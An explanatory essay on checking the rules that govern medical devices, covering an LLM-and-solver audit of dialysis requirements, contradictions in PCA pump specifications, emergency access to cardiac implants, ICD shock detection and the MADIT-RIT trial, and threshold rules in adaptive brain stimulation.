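In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) use this kind of disagreement as a test. Both examples come from the 64 hemodialysis requirements they tried it on. Their system, VERIMED, uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) to translate each requirement into a formula five times. The translations can differ because the model's output is partly random.

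An SMT solver, which checks whether formulas combining true/false conditions and arithmetic can all hold at once, then compares the translations two at a time. It searches for a state that one formula allows and the other forbids. If no such state exists, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver returns the state it found, such as a dialysate temperature of exactly 33°C. The language model uses that example to rewrite the English, and the cycle repeats until all the translations agree. A person then reviews the new wording. In the temperature rule, the rewriting added the word "inclusive".

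After this screening, the language model translates the whole set into a single formal model, and the solver runs four audits on it.

| Audit | What the solver searches for | Result for the 64 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A state that obeys every rule | Found |
| Vacuousness | A state in which the rule's "if" part holds | Found for all 39 conditional rules |
| Violatability | A state that breaks the rule | Found for all 64 |
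| Redundancy | A state that breaks this rule but obeys all the others | None for 2 of the 64 |

VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements as ambiguity-sensitive, meaning that their translations were not all equivalent. It flagged none after the rewriting. The total of 12 is probably more reliable than the details reported for individual requirements, because Hall and Eiers list 14 distinct readings for one requirement, but five translations can yield at most five.

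One of the two redundant requirements puts the machine into bypass, which keeps the dialysate away from the filter, when the fluid's conductivity, a measure of its salt content, leaves the permitted range. Another requirement is that the conductivity "must be within 12.5 to 16.0 mS/cm". Adding that requirement to the model as a formula rules out every state with conductivity outside the range, so the bypass rule never applies. An engineer who relied on this result might delete the rule and leave the machine with no response to fluid of the wrong strength.

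Hall and Eiers sensibly treat redundancy as a reason for review rather than proof of a fault. But the underlying problem seems to be a formalization error. In English, "must" can express an obligation that is sometimes breached, but the formula records it as a fact. Deontic logics, which are logics of obligation and permission, distinguish "ought to hold" from "holds", while the formulas VERIMED uses do not. The other redundant rule fits the same pattern. It stops the blood pump and sounds an alarm if the pressure in the returning line falls below a limit, but a neighbouring requirement states that the pressure always stays at least 22.5 mmHg away from that limit.

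### Planted faults and test questions

To test whether the method could detect mistakes, Hall and Eiers made 256 faulty versions of the requirements, four for each. The faults followed patterns in the FDA's adverse event reports for dialysis machines, such as a suppressed alarm or a wrong limit. The solver found that 249 of the faulty formulas (97.3%) were not equivalent to the originals, which counted as detection. Engineers on a real project have no correct original to compare with, so the result shows that the formulas are sensitive to changes but is little evidence that the method would find a fault that was there from the start.

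In a second experiment, Hall and Eiers wrote one plausible fault for each requirement by hand and put the faults into the set one at a time. Comparison with the originals exposed 63 of the 64 faults. The consistency audit would have caught none, because every faulty set remained consistent.

One of the faults reversed the rule that disconnects the filter and sounds an alarm when the dialysate falls below 33°C. Another requirement still called for disconnection whenever the temperature left its limits, so on a plain reading no machine could obey both in cold fluid. The solver still reported the set as consistent, because it only had to find one state that obeyed every rule, and neither of the conflicting rules applies when the dialysate is at 37°C. To expose the conflict, an analyst would have to repeat the check with each rule's "if" part assumed true, which none of the four audits does.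 For the reversed rule, this would mean searching for a state with cold fluid that obeys the whole set.

Hall and Eiers also tested whether the formal model could correct a language model's answers. They prepared 65 questions, such as what the machine must do if the dialysate reaches 43°C during start-up (disconnect the filter from the fluid, go into bypass and sound an alarm). The language model answered, the solver checked the answer against the formal model, and the language model had up to five more attempts.

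| Feedback after a rejected answer | Answers accepted in the end |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A notice that the answer was wrong | 58.5% |
| The requirements it broke | 80.0% |
| The requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

In each condition, about half of the first answers passed, so the differences arose in later attempts. This is good evidence that a concrete counterexample helps a language model repair its answer. However, the counterexample came with a list of the lines in the answer that conflicted with it, and part of the gain may have come from that list.

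The solver scored each answer against the formal model that the language model had generated, so the 98.5% measures agreement with that model rather than correctness in the ordinary sense. If a formula misstated a requirement, the solver would pass an answer that repeated the mistake and fail one that followed the English.

### Agreement and intention

Five translations by the same language model can share a misreading, and rewriting a rule can make the translations agree by changing the rule. In the original text, the pump for the anticoagulant (a drug that stops the blood from clotting) doses "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten rule requires exactly the set rate and drops the volume. In another requirement, the blood pump "cannot be started anymore" once someone has confirmed that the filter is empty. The new version also forbids keeping the pump running, so a pump that was already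 on would have to stop. The requirement's author may have wanted this, or it may interrupt a planned step, but all five translations of the new text agree either way. The temperature rule now refers to the temperature "setting" instead of the "parameter", which suggests a limit on what staff may select rather than on how hot the fluid gets.

Hall and Eiers leave the final wording to a human reviewer, who could catch all three changes. Their method relies on this review more than the fall from 12 ambiguous requirements to none suggests. A reviewer who sees only that the translations now agree has little reason to look for a missing volume.

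Hall and Eiers also translated the formulas back into English and then into logic again. The new formulas were equivalent to the originals for all 64 hemodialysis requirements and 135 of the 144 PCA pump requirements. The other nine were equivalent after one round of repair. This check catches translations that lose information, such as a dropped "otherwise" branch. But a formula that wrongly excludes 40°C becomes an English sentence that also excludes 40°C, so the check misses the error. The PCA pump's requirements passed even though Vašíček and colleagues had found that they lack a rule against one kind of overdose.

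The list of variables limits the method further. Hall and Eiers fixed 85 variables in advance and included the list in every request to the language model. Sharing the list lets the separate formulas fit together in one model, but it also removes a major source of disagreement between the translations. Engineers often misunderstand each other over what a word refers to, for instance whether "flow" is the flow the pump is set to or the flow a sensor measures. If the list has a single variable for both, all five translations will use it and agree. The one hand-written fault that escaped detection did so because the variables could not express how it differed from the original.

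For implants, time is probably the greater obstacle. Each VERIMED formula describes a single moment, so Hall and Eiers had to approximate requirements such as "the blood pump stops and remains stopped". Almost every pacemaker rule is about elapsed time. A formula could express "pace after 1,000 ms" using a variable for the time since the last beat, but a single-moment formula cannot specify that the variable increases as time passes and resets when the heart beats. Event calculus represents such changes directly. Hall and Eiers tested only hemodialysis and PCA pump requirements and make no claim about devices that work differently.

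### Contradictions in the PCA pump documents

Contradictions are easier to find when the same behaviour is described twice, as it is in the PCA pump's scripts and requirements. Vašíček and colleagues ran the normal-use and exception scripts on their event calculus version of the requirements. All seven variants of the normal scripts ran as written, but 12 of the 29 variants of the exception scripts failed. The missing overdose rule explains one failure, and most of the others appear to be plain contradictions between two parts of the text.

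*Open PCA Pump Requirements* (2020) gives two different times for the same alarm. When a bolus that the patient has requested flows too fast, the exception script has the pump sound an alarm after more than 10 seconds, but the corresponding requirement gives more than 1 minute. The script uses 1 minute for the slower bolus that a clinician orders, so perhaps someone copied that figure into the requirement by mistake. Either time might be acceptable in practice, but a pump built from the requirements will fail tests based on the scripts.

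The documents also disagree about what the pump does after this alarm. The script's list of outcomes has the pump halt the infusion, but the script's third step, on the next page, has it run at its lowest flow, 1 ml an hour. According to Vašíček and colleagues, the table of alarm responses also requires the lowest flow. Halting looks safer because a pump that is already delivering more than programmed may not slow to 1 ml an hour when commanded. But a halted line can clot, and then the patient gets no pain relief until a nurse replaces the line.

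A third disagreement concerns a nearly empty reservoir. The script limits the pump to its baseline flow, whereas the model built from the requirements drops it to the lowest flow, which is probably why all three variants of that script failed.

The people who wrote the specification confirmed the issues that Vašíček and colleagues reported. Such errors are easy to repair at this stage, since someone only has to decide which version is right. They also show that careful reading is not enough, because researchers had studied this specification for years and two of the conflicting statements about halting are within a page of each other.

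Other conflicts in the document are deliberate and are resolved by a priority. If a patient presses the button while a clinician's slower bolus is running, the rules for both boluses apply, but the pump cannot follow each independently. The patient's bolus must take precedence, and the clinician's must resume afterwards. The basic rule that pressing the button delivers a bolus has a footnote, "Subject to safety constraints", which a programmer has to replace with a list of the constraints.

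### Emergency access to an implant

Some rules conflict however well they are written. An implant exchanges radio messages with a programmer, the device that clinicians use to read and change its settings. To keep strangers from reprogramming it or triggering a shock, the implant should accept commands only from a programmer that proves its identity, usually with a secret key. But if the patient collapses far from home, staff at the nearest hospital have no key and may need access within minutes. *Can Formal Security Verification Really Be Optional?* (Duguma, You and colleagues, 2021) lists emergency access among the security requirements for implants and calls it a paradox, because it has to override other requirements on the same list.

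*Addressing Safety and Security Contradictions in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sun, Mohan and colleagues, 2009) proposes a formal framework for detecting such conflicts early. Once designers have found a conflict, they still need a way to decide what the implant should do.

The usual logical tool is a defeasible rule, whose conclusion stands unless a stronger rule that also applies supports the opposite. In ordinary logic, an extra fact never removes a conclusion. With defeasible rules it can, so "refuse this command" may follow from the facts until the implant learns that there is an emergency. Three rules are enough to show how this works:

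```
key rule:        programmer has the key      →  accept its commands
lockout rule:    programmer has no key       →  refuse its commands
emergency rule:  patient is in an emergency  →  accept all commands
```

If the emergency rule and the lockout rule were strict implications, a command sent without a key during an emergency would have to be both accepted and refused, so a solver would derive that such a command cannot occur. If they are defeasible rules and neither has priority, cautious versions of defeasible logic draw no conclusion about the command, and an answer set program can return two answer sets, one in which it is accepted and one in which it is refused. But an implant that does nothing with a command has in effect refused it, so the designers have to decide which rule takes priority.

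| Situation | If the emergency rule is stronger | If the lockout rule is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| No emergency, and a stranger without the key sends a command | Refuses (right) | Refuses (right) |
| The patient has collapsed, and a doctor without the key sends a command | Accepts (right) | Refuses (wrong) |
| The patient has collapsed, and an attacker without the key sends a command | Accepts (wrong) | Refuses (right) |

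Ranking the emergency rule higher gives the right result for the doctor but the wrong one for the attacker, and ranking it lower does the reverse. No ranking can get both cases right, because the same two rules apply in each and a ranking only determines which one takes precedence. The implant correctly recognises the emergency both times, but it lacks the information to distinguish the doctor from the attacker.

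A general principle such as "safety before security" does not help either, because both rules are meant to protect the patient, one from a delay in treatment and the other from a malicious command.

### Looking for the missing fact

Many proposals for emergency access are meant to supply that fact. *Security Trade-offs in Cyber Physical Systems* (AlTawy and Youssef, 2016) reviewed them and found weaknesses in each. Four of these proposals show the range.

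| Scheme | What opens the implant | How an attacker could get in | When a doctor could be locked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloaker | A device worn by the patient does not answer | Jam the answer | Staff do not find and remove the device |
| Zero-power authentication | A microphone on the skin picks up a key as sound from a module under it | Record the sound from 0.9 m away | Staff cannot find the right spot |
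| Two-level biometrics | Fingerprint pattern, height and eye colour match, then the iris | Reuse data that earlier staff have seen | A seizure hides the iris |
| Heart-to-Heart | The programmer's reading of the heartbeat matches the implant's | Work out the heartbeat from a video of the patient's face | The two readings differ too much |

Most of these schemes replace the question of whether there is an emergency with one that is easier for the implant to check, usually whether the programmer is touching the patient or close by. The rationale is that anyone near enough to touch an unconscious patient could do harm more simply. AlTawy and Youssef partly accept this reasoning but add that an attack through the implant is stealthy and hard to trace. Requiring proximity can also provide less protection than it appears to. In one experiment, an attacker with an ordinary microphone recovered the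 zero-power scheme's key from 0.9 m away with a 99.88% success rate.

Several schemes define an emergency, but in different ways. In the Cloaker, an emergency means that the worn device does not reply. Heart-to-Heart drops all access control if the implant finds no pulse. In Emergency Aware Access Control, the implant detects the emergency, which may be heart failure or a dangerous fall in blood sugar. The worn device then looks for a registered doctor nearby and gives that doctor temporary access. Of these schemes, only this one tries to keep attackers out during a real emergency, and it locks the implant if the worn device is lost or no nearby doctor agrees to help. A hospital would treat a patient with a serious head injury and a normal heartbeat as an emergency, but Heart-to-Heart would not. The choice of priority therefore depends on what "emergency" means, and Duguma and colleagues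 ask for a clear definition.

Duguma and colleagues also found that only two of the seven access protocols they compared supported emergency access. One of the two had passed its designers' automated security check. When Duguma and colleagues analysed it again in a different logic, they could show that the two devices had authenticated each other only by assuming that the random numbers in their messages were fresh. Those assumptions fail if an attacker can replay old numbers. The logic they used has known difficulties representing protocols accurately, so the disagreement may come from the translation rather than the protocol. As with the dialysate problem, there are two formal versions of one design and no agreement on which is faithful.

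The emergency rule should probably take priority for most patients. People with heart implants do collapse, while the attacks that AlTawy and Youssef describe as feasible were laboratory demonstrations. They prefer open access in an emergency to the scheme that searches for a doctor, and they report that medical staff, given a choice of approaches, favoured worn devices that allow access to the implant when removed. A patient with reason to fear a targeted attack might reasonably want the opposite ranking.

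### Whether an explicit priority helps

Supporters of logical rules can reasonably reply that every implant that accepts commands resolves this conflict somehow. If nobody writes down a priority, it is implicit in the order in which the software tests its conditions. A written priority such as "The emergency rule overrides the lockout rule" is one line that a cardiologist can read and object to, just like the pacing rules. A solver can also list every combination of facts in which two rules conflict. This helps because 64 requirements make 2,016 pairs, and few reviewers would check them all by hand.

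Changing a priority after someone has objected is harder. AlTawy and Youssef write that US approval of a new security mechanism could be delayed by up to seven years, and a mechanism that needs new hardware cannot be added to implants already in patients. The inspection is therefore most useful before the device goes on sale.

The list of conflicts also can't separate cases that the variables don't distinguish. For the three rules above, the solver would report a single conflict, an emergency in which the programmer has no key. That entry would cover both the doctor and the attacker. A reviewer who pictured only the doctor would approve the priority.

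AlTawy and Youssef give two examples of this kind of oversight from outside medicine. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that the crew could lock against intruders. In 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 used the lock to keep the captain out and crashed the aircraft, apparently on purpose. The makers of a European luxury car gave priority to escape instead, and had the doors unlock under heavy pressure on the roof, as in a rollover. Thieves found they could open the car by jumping on the roof.

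## Telling when a rule applies

The emergency rule for implants works only if the implant can detect when its patient is in an emergency. Most safety rules for implants similarly depend on the device detecting when they apply. A cardiologist may want an ICD to shock a dangerous heart rhythm, but the device can measure only the voltages on its leads. Engineers therefore substitute a condition it can compute, such as "at least 30 of the last 40 beats came less than 320 ms after the beat before".

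The rule is meant to apply when the heart is in a dangerous rhythm, which the device detects by counting short intervals. This method can lead to two kinds of error. If the count reaches 30 while a young patient is running for a bus, the device applies the rule to a harmless rhythm. If a dangerous rhythm is slightly slower than the cut-off, the device misses it. Cardiologists describe a detector by its sensitivity, the share of dangerous episodes it catches, and its specificity, the share of harmless episodes it leaves alone.

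The ICD breaks no rule when it makes either error, just as the two-rule pacemaker broke none when it mistook lead noise for heartbeats. A proof that the device always shocks after 30 short intervals out of 40 would also hold for a device that shocks healthy runners. An engineer could correct the translation mistakes in the dialysis rules once somebody noticed them, whereas the engineers who build an ICD already know that short intervals and danger are different things. They count intervals because the device cannot measure danger directly.

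### How an ICD classifies a fast heartbeat

*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains that an ICD first checks heart rate and duration. The physician divides fast heart rates into zones and chooses a treatment for each, often bursts of pacing in a slower zone and a shock in the fastest. The device then waits until enough beats have fallen into a zone. In the fastest zone, the count allows some long intervals between beats, because the signal during ventricular fibrillation (a chaotic quivering that pumps no blood) is so small and irregular that the device misses some beats.

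Rules that used only rate and duration would cause many false alarms. The heart's upper chambers, the atria, can race and make the ventricles beat fast even when nothing is wrong with the ventricles. Such a rhythm rarely needs a shock. ICDs therefore have additional rules, called discriminators, based on how suddenly the rhythm started, how regular it is, the shape of the signal, and the timing of atrial beats relative to ventricular beats.

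Medtronic's PR Logic is a good public example of explicit rules in a marketed implant. It runs in ICDs with leads in both an atrium and a ventricle, and is named after the P wave of an atrial beat and the R wave of a ventricular one. A 1996 Medtronic patent, *Prioritized rule based method and apparatus for diagnosis and treatment of arrhythmias*, describes a scheme of this kind. Each rule has one or more clauses and "fires" while all of them are true. Some rules trigger treatment and others inhibit it. If several fire at once, the one with the highest priority determines the device's response, much as a ranking resolved the conflict between the emergency and lockout rules. Brown, Christensen and Gillberg describe PR Logic itself as a set of hierarchical rules in *Improved Discrimination of VT from SVT in Dual-Chamber ICDs*.

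Two of its rules look roughly like this, and the double rule overrides the atrial rule:

```
atrial rule:  sudden fast rhythm, two P for every R    →  withhold treatment
double rule:  the same, but R is regular and P and R
              are unrelated in time                    →  treat
```

The double rule protects a patient whose atria are racing while the ventricles have developed a dangerous rhythm of their own. *Inappropriate Detection of a Supraventricular Tachycardia as Dual Tachycardia* (Thachil, Chennapragada and Calambur, 2014) gives the measurements that "regular" and "unrelated" also need. The device sorts the last 18 intervals between ventricular beats into bins 10 ms wide, and the rhythm is regular if the two fullest bins hold at least 14. For each of the last 8 ventricular beats, it measures the time since the most recent atrial beat. P and R are unrelated if at least 4 of these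 times differ from their mean by 40 ms or more. An interval with no atrial beat in it also counts towards the 4.

### A wrong shock from rules that worked as written

Thachil and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who came to hospital after repeated shocks from an ICD he had received four years earlier. He had atrial flutter, a fast, regular beating of the atria, and every second beat reached his ventricles. The ICD at first classified the rhythm correctly and withheld treatment. Then a single beat came through with different timing, and the measured times from P to R, which had been between 0 and 10 ms, began to range from 0 to 180 ms. The double rule then applied, and the device tried pacing without success and delivered a shock.

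A tiny change in the heart's timing could produce such a jump, as these invented figures show. Suppose the atria beat every 185 ms and the ventricles every 370 ms. If an atrial beat comes 5 ms before the ventricular beat, the device records 5 ms and rounds it down to 0. If the atrial beat comes 5 ms after the ventricular beat, the device measures from the previous atrial beat and records 180 ms. A 10 ms shift in the heart has changed the measurement by 180 ms. Four readings of 0 and four of 180 have a mean of 90, so all eight differ from the mean by more than 40 ms, and the device treats two linked rhythms as unrelated.

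The atrial beat just before a ventricular beat is often not the one that caused it, because the signal needs time to travel between the chambers. Thachil and colleagues suggest making the algorithm reject impossibly short intervals between the two beats and adding Medtronic's Wavelet discriminator, which compares the shape of the ventricular signal with its shape in normal rhythm. But in a study that used Wavelet as the only discriminator, it misclassified 39.7% of 885 atrial-type episodes as ventricular.

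One case cannot show how often PR Logic fails this way.

### The MADIT-RIT trial

For years, cardiologists set ICDs to react quickly, and at fairly low heart rates, because they believed rapid treatment was necessary to prevent sudden death, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*. The MADIT-RIT trial tested this belief. Moss, Schuger and colleagues, who published the results in 2012, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings and followed them for 1.4 years on average. All had received an ICD as a precaution, without having had a cardiac arrest. The table gives the delay before treatment at each heart rate, and the hazard ratios for wrong treatment (a needless shock or burst of pacing) and for death, relative to the conventional setting.

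| Setting | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 | 250 and above | First wrong treatment | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 s | 1 s | 1 s | 1 | 1 |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Delayed | 60 s | 12 s | 2.5 s | 0.24 | 0.56 |

A hazard ratio of 0.21 means that, at any given time, the risk was 79% lower than with the conventional setting. Doctors had changed only the numbers used to identify a "dangerous rhythm". The devices followed their settings in all three groups, so compliance with the rules cannot explain the difference.

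The evidence is strong on wrong treatment but weaker on deaths. The 95% confidence interval for death ran from 0.24 to 0.85 in the high-rate group and from 0.30 to 1.02 in the delayed group, so the delayed result is compatible with no effect. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the findings hypothesis-generating and raises the possibility that bursts of pacing do harm. In *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues also said that the cause of the lower mortality had not been fully evaluated.

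Treatment of genuine ventricular rhythms also fell, without an increase in bad outcomes. The American College of Cardiology takes this as a sign that many of the slower ones end on their own. If so, the conventional settings relied on two assumptions that can fail: that short intervals indicate a ventricular rhythm, and that a ventricular rhythm is dangerous. Even a device that identified the rhythm correctly could treat a patient who did not need it. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* makes a similar point about judging these devices: stopping a fast ventricular rhythm does not show that the patient would otherwise have died.

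Other trials support longer waits. In PREPARE, 9% of patients received a shock in the first year with slower detection and less aggressive settings, compared with 17% without them. ADVANCE III compared a count of 18 out of 24 short intervals with one of 30 out of 40, and the longer count reduced wrong shocks without causing more fainting. At the 320 ms cut-off, 30 intervals take about 9.6 seconds and 18 take about 5.8, so the longer count adds roughly 4 seconds of delay.

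### Current settings and rates of wrong shocks

These results changed practice. In *Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction*, Koya, Temma and colleagues (2025) still use as their standard a 2015 international consensus statement and its 2019 update, which recommend delaying or avoiding shocks for rhythms that stop by themselves. They note that Western hospitals have widely adopted this advice, but its effect in Asian patients, who more often have other types of heart disease, was unclear. *Clinical performance of subcutaneous vs. transvenous implantable defibrillator* (2025) describes how one centre routinely programs devices for patients who have not had a dangerous rhythm before. The centre sets a single zone that requires 30 intervals at 250 beats a minute, or a little over 7 seconds.

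Wrong shocks remain fairly common. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* (2026) reports that 7.1% of patients had one within a year of receiving an ICD whose lead lies outside the heart and blood vessels. In registries of ICDs with a lead under the skin, the rate is 6.7% to 8.7%. Devices with a lead inside the heart typically give fewer wrong shocks because they pick up a cleaner signal.

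Children do worse, with wrong shocks in 22% of patients over 14 years in *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* (2026). The causes included a fast but normal heartbeat during exercise, broken leads and interference from muscles. The rate fell rapidly after doctors raised the cut-off, eventually to 230–250 beats a minute, and lengthened the count. The study found no loss of sensitivity for life-threatening rhythms.

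### Why a good detector still misfires

Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. Imagine an ICD rule that catches 99% of dangerous episodes and misfires on only 1% of harmless ones. Its patient has 1 dangerous episode and 50 harmless ones a year. The expected numbers of shocks are

right shocks = 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 a year

wrong shocks = 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 a year

and the wrong share is 0.5 / (0.99 + 0.5), or about a third. The harmless episodes are so much more numerous that even a small misfire rate adds up. Changing one figure at a time shows how sensitive the result is.

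| Dangerous episodes a year | Harmless episodes a year | Misfire rate | Right shocks a year | Wrong shocks a year | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 1% | 0.099 | 0.5 | 83% |
| 1 | 50 | 10% | 0.99 | 5 | 83% |
| 1 | 5 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.05 | 5% |

A misfire rate of 10% is realistic for older discriminators. *Selecting Dual Chamber or Single Chamber Implantable Defibrillators* (2003) cites specificities as high as 80% to 90% for devices with an atrial lead, meaning they misfire on 10% to 20% of harmless episodes. Very few patients get five wrong shocks a year, presumably because most harmless episodes are too slow or too short to reach the discriminators. Higher cut-offs and longer waits move a patient towards the last row of the table.

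They do not remove the problem, because the patients who now receive ICDs as a precaution seldom have a dangerous episode. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 such patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. Each year about 3.5% of them received appropriate treatment and 2% received inappropriate treatment. Both rates are very low, but inappropriate treatment still makes up about 36% of the total, which is close to the invented figure of a third only by coincidence.

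### Thresholds in adaptive brain stimulation

Doctors would like an adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease to raise the current when symptoms return and lower it when the patient has had enough stimulation, but the disease has no sign as clear as a heartbeat. The device can record the local field potential, the combined electrical activity of many nerve cells near the electrode. In many patients, the part of this signal between about 13 and 30 cycles a second, called the beta band, grows stronger as medication wears off and weaker when medication or stimulation takes effect.

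*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes two sets of threshold rules in Medtronic's Percept stimulator.

| Beta power | Single-threshold mode | Dual-threshold mode |
|---|---|---|
| Above the (upper) threshold | Current rises to its upper limit, in 250 ms by default | Current rises slowly, over 2.5 minutes by default |
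| Between the two thresholds | Does not arise | Current stays the same |
| Below the (lower) threshold | Current falls to its lower limit, in 250 ms by default | Current falls slowly, over 5 minutes by default |

The clinician first finds the upper and lower limits on the stimulation current. The upper limit is the highest current that controls symptoms safely while the patient is off medication, and the lower limit is the lowest that controls them while the patient is on medication. To set the thresholds for the dual-threshold mode, the clinician sets the current to its lower limit and averages beta power over 30 seconds. That average becomes the upper threshold, since weak stimulation leaves beta power high. A second recording at the upper current limit gives the lower threshold.

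Limits on the current also reduce the harm from a wrong reading. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) followed eight patients. Among those who stayed on the adaptive setting, the current varied by only 0.58 milliamperes on average. A stimulator that misreads the signal gives slightly too much or too little current until the reading recovers, whereas an ICD that misreads the heart's rhythm may give a full shock that isn't needed or withhold one that is.

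However, beta power is only loosely linked to symptoms. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) reports that beta activity explains only about 17% to 20% of the differences in symptom severity between patients. It may track changes within one patient better. Beta activity reflects slowness and stiffness but not tremor, so the beta band provides no suitable measurement for a rule such as "if there is too much tremor, raise the current". Patients with tremor nevertheless did no worse in recent trials, and nobody has a firm explanation.

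Movement can also contaminate the signal. Busch and colleagues confirmed that walking raised one patient's beta reading, mainly through electrical artefacts, and that the stimulator increased the current as a result. They warn of a loop in patients with dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that too much treatment can cause. The movements raise the reading, the stimulator increases the current, and the extra current makes the movements worse. For the patient whose reading rose with walking, they lowered the upper limit on the current, relied on the brain hemisphere with fewer artefacts, and made the device wait 3.6 seconds before responding.

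### Who could use the adaptive mode

The ADAPT-PD trial tested both modes at home in people who were already stable on continuous stimulation. It enrolled 68 people, and 57 of them (84%) had a strong enough signal. Some doctors had screened candidates beforehand, so the share among all patients may be lower. The researchers evaluated 40 people in the dual-threshold mode and 35 in the single-threshold mode. Since 30 people tolerated both, 45 of the 68 (about two thirds) reached evaluation.

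*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the trial's results. Participants kept diaries of the hours when their symptoms were under control without troublesome dyskinesia. The researchers counted an adaptive mode as adequate if it reduced a participant's total by less than two hours a day compared with continuous stimulation. The dual-threshold mode was adequate for 91% of participants and the single-threshold mode for 79%. All but one of the side effects from stimulation resolved during setup and adjustment.

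Koeglsperger and colleagues report that 22 people had more good hours in the dual-threshold mode than on continuous stimulation, and 13 had fewer. In the single-threshold mode, 13 had more and 16 had fewer. The 91% figure is therefore not the share of people who improved, and the researchers chose the two-hour limit after the fact. The trial is reasonable evidence that people who get through the setup can tolerate the rules, and weaker evidence that the rules work better than a constant current.

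Medtronic (2025) announced the system's clearance for the European Union and the United Kingdom on 13 January 2025, and Medtronic's US announcement (2025) of FDA approval followed on 24 February. Setup remains demanding. The trial allowed up to two months for adjustment, and Busch and colleagues needed an average of 7.8 visits per patient, with a range of 4 to 13. One of their eight patients gave up because the visits were too burdensome for the expected benefit. Such patients can fall back on continuous stimulation at their earlier setting, which they have already lived with.

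### Tuning, sensors and uncertainty

Defenders of rules can say that these are problems of calibration, and that doctors should fit the thresholds to each patient. With brain stimulators, no single threshold would have worked for every patient, since the upper thresholds that Busch and colleagues settled on ranged from 225 to 3,160 in the device's units. The ICD of the man with atrial flutter treated rhythms of 155 beats a minute or faster, and Thachil and colleagues think a cut-off of 180 could have prevented his shocks.

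But tuned thresholds go out of date. In 3 of the 16 brain hemispheres that Busch and colleagues studied, beta power drifted over several days and the current stopped adapting properly until they reset the thresholds. Tuning also requires examples. A neurologist can watch a patient's symptoms come and go within an afternoon, but a cardiologist may never see a patient's lethal rhythm before the ICD has to detect it. The gains in MADIT-RIT came from uniform settings for whole groups, which suggests that better defaults can help a great deal where individual tuning is impractical.

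Adding sensors is another possible remedy, and the atrial lead is the obvious test case. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks in single versus dual chamber* reanalysed a trial of ICDs with and without one. Among patients without an atrial lead, significantly fewer had inappropriate shocks when the analysis counted only shocks at heart rates of at least 200 beats a minute, rather than at least 170. The cut-off made no difference among patients with the lead. The extra lead may therefore prevent some of the same inappropriate shocks as a higher cut-off, though the trial's original plan did not include this analysis. *Head-to-Head Comparison of Single- Versus Dual-Chamber ICD Discriminators for Tachyarrhythmia Detection* (2025) calls the earlier evidence on the two designs limited and inconclusive.

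A new sensor also adds measurements that can cause the rules to give wrong results. The man with flutter had an atrial lead, and the double rule went wrong on the timing that lead supplied. Manufacturers respond by adding checks. *Arrhythmic episodes in patients implanted with a cardioverter-defibrillator* lists several in Medtronic's devices, including one that compares two views of the signal to detect lead noise and one that confirms the rhythm again after the ICD has charged for a shock. These checks probably help, but each has its own cut-offs and can produce its own errors.

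The more fundamental reply is that rules should represent uncertainty instead of turning every reading into a yes or a no. A rule could estimate the probability *p* that the rhythm is dangerous and deliver a shock if

*p* × (harm of a missed episode) > (1 − *p*) × (harm of a wrong shock).

If a missed episode is 100 times as bad as a wrong shock, the device should shock whenever *p*, the probability that the episode is dangerous, exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. In the invented example, an episode that triggers the rule has a 66% chance of being dangerous, so the shock is justified even though about a third of such shocks are wrong.

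The formula appears to favour the quick reactions that did badly in MADIT-RIT, but it leaves out an ICD's option to wait a few seconds and check again. Waiting does little harm if the patient still has a pulse, and many rhythms end in the meantime. In *AHA: Patients benefit with changes in ICD programming*, Stuart quotes Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic, who advised doctors to favour "waiting for certainty of detection". Wilkoff accepted that devices would then systematically miss some important rhythms.

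Explicit probabilities would make the device's decisions less transparent. A cardiologist can object to "30 of 40 intervals" but would find it harder to judge an estimate of 66%, which depends on how often this patient has harmless episodes. No one knows the ratio of harms precisely, either. A detector trained on recorded episodes might give better estimates, but it would still need a cut-off for action.

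Even simple rules can take some account of uncertainty by delaying treatment. The delayed setting in the MADIT-RIT trial waited 60 seconds before treating a heart rate of 170–199 beats a minute, at which a patient can often stay conscious and the rhythm may well be harmless. It waited only 2.5 seconds at 250 and above, where the rhythm is more likely to be lethal and the patient may collapse within seconds.

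## Scaling rule sets and their analysis

Most of the remedies described so far make the rule set larger by adding an exception for magnets, a priority for emergencies or another check on the timing of atrial beats. The fourth premise of the argument is that engineers can still analyse the rules, and the device can still run them, at the size a real product needs. Size causes different problems for the people who write the rules, the solver that checks them before use and the processor in the implant. A solver may need an hour on a workstation to analyse rules that a tiny chip can run, because the chip never has to repeat the analysis.

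### Writing sixty rules

A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the rules in any pair might interact. Ten rules make 45 pairs, and sixty make 1,770. Sixty rules also make 34,220 groups of three and more than a billion billion groups of all sizes. Nearly all of these groups are harmless, but nobody knows in advance which ones are harmful.

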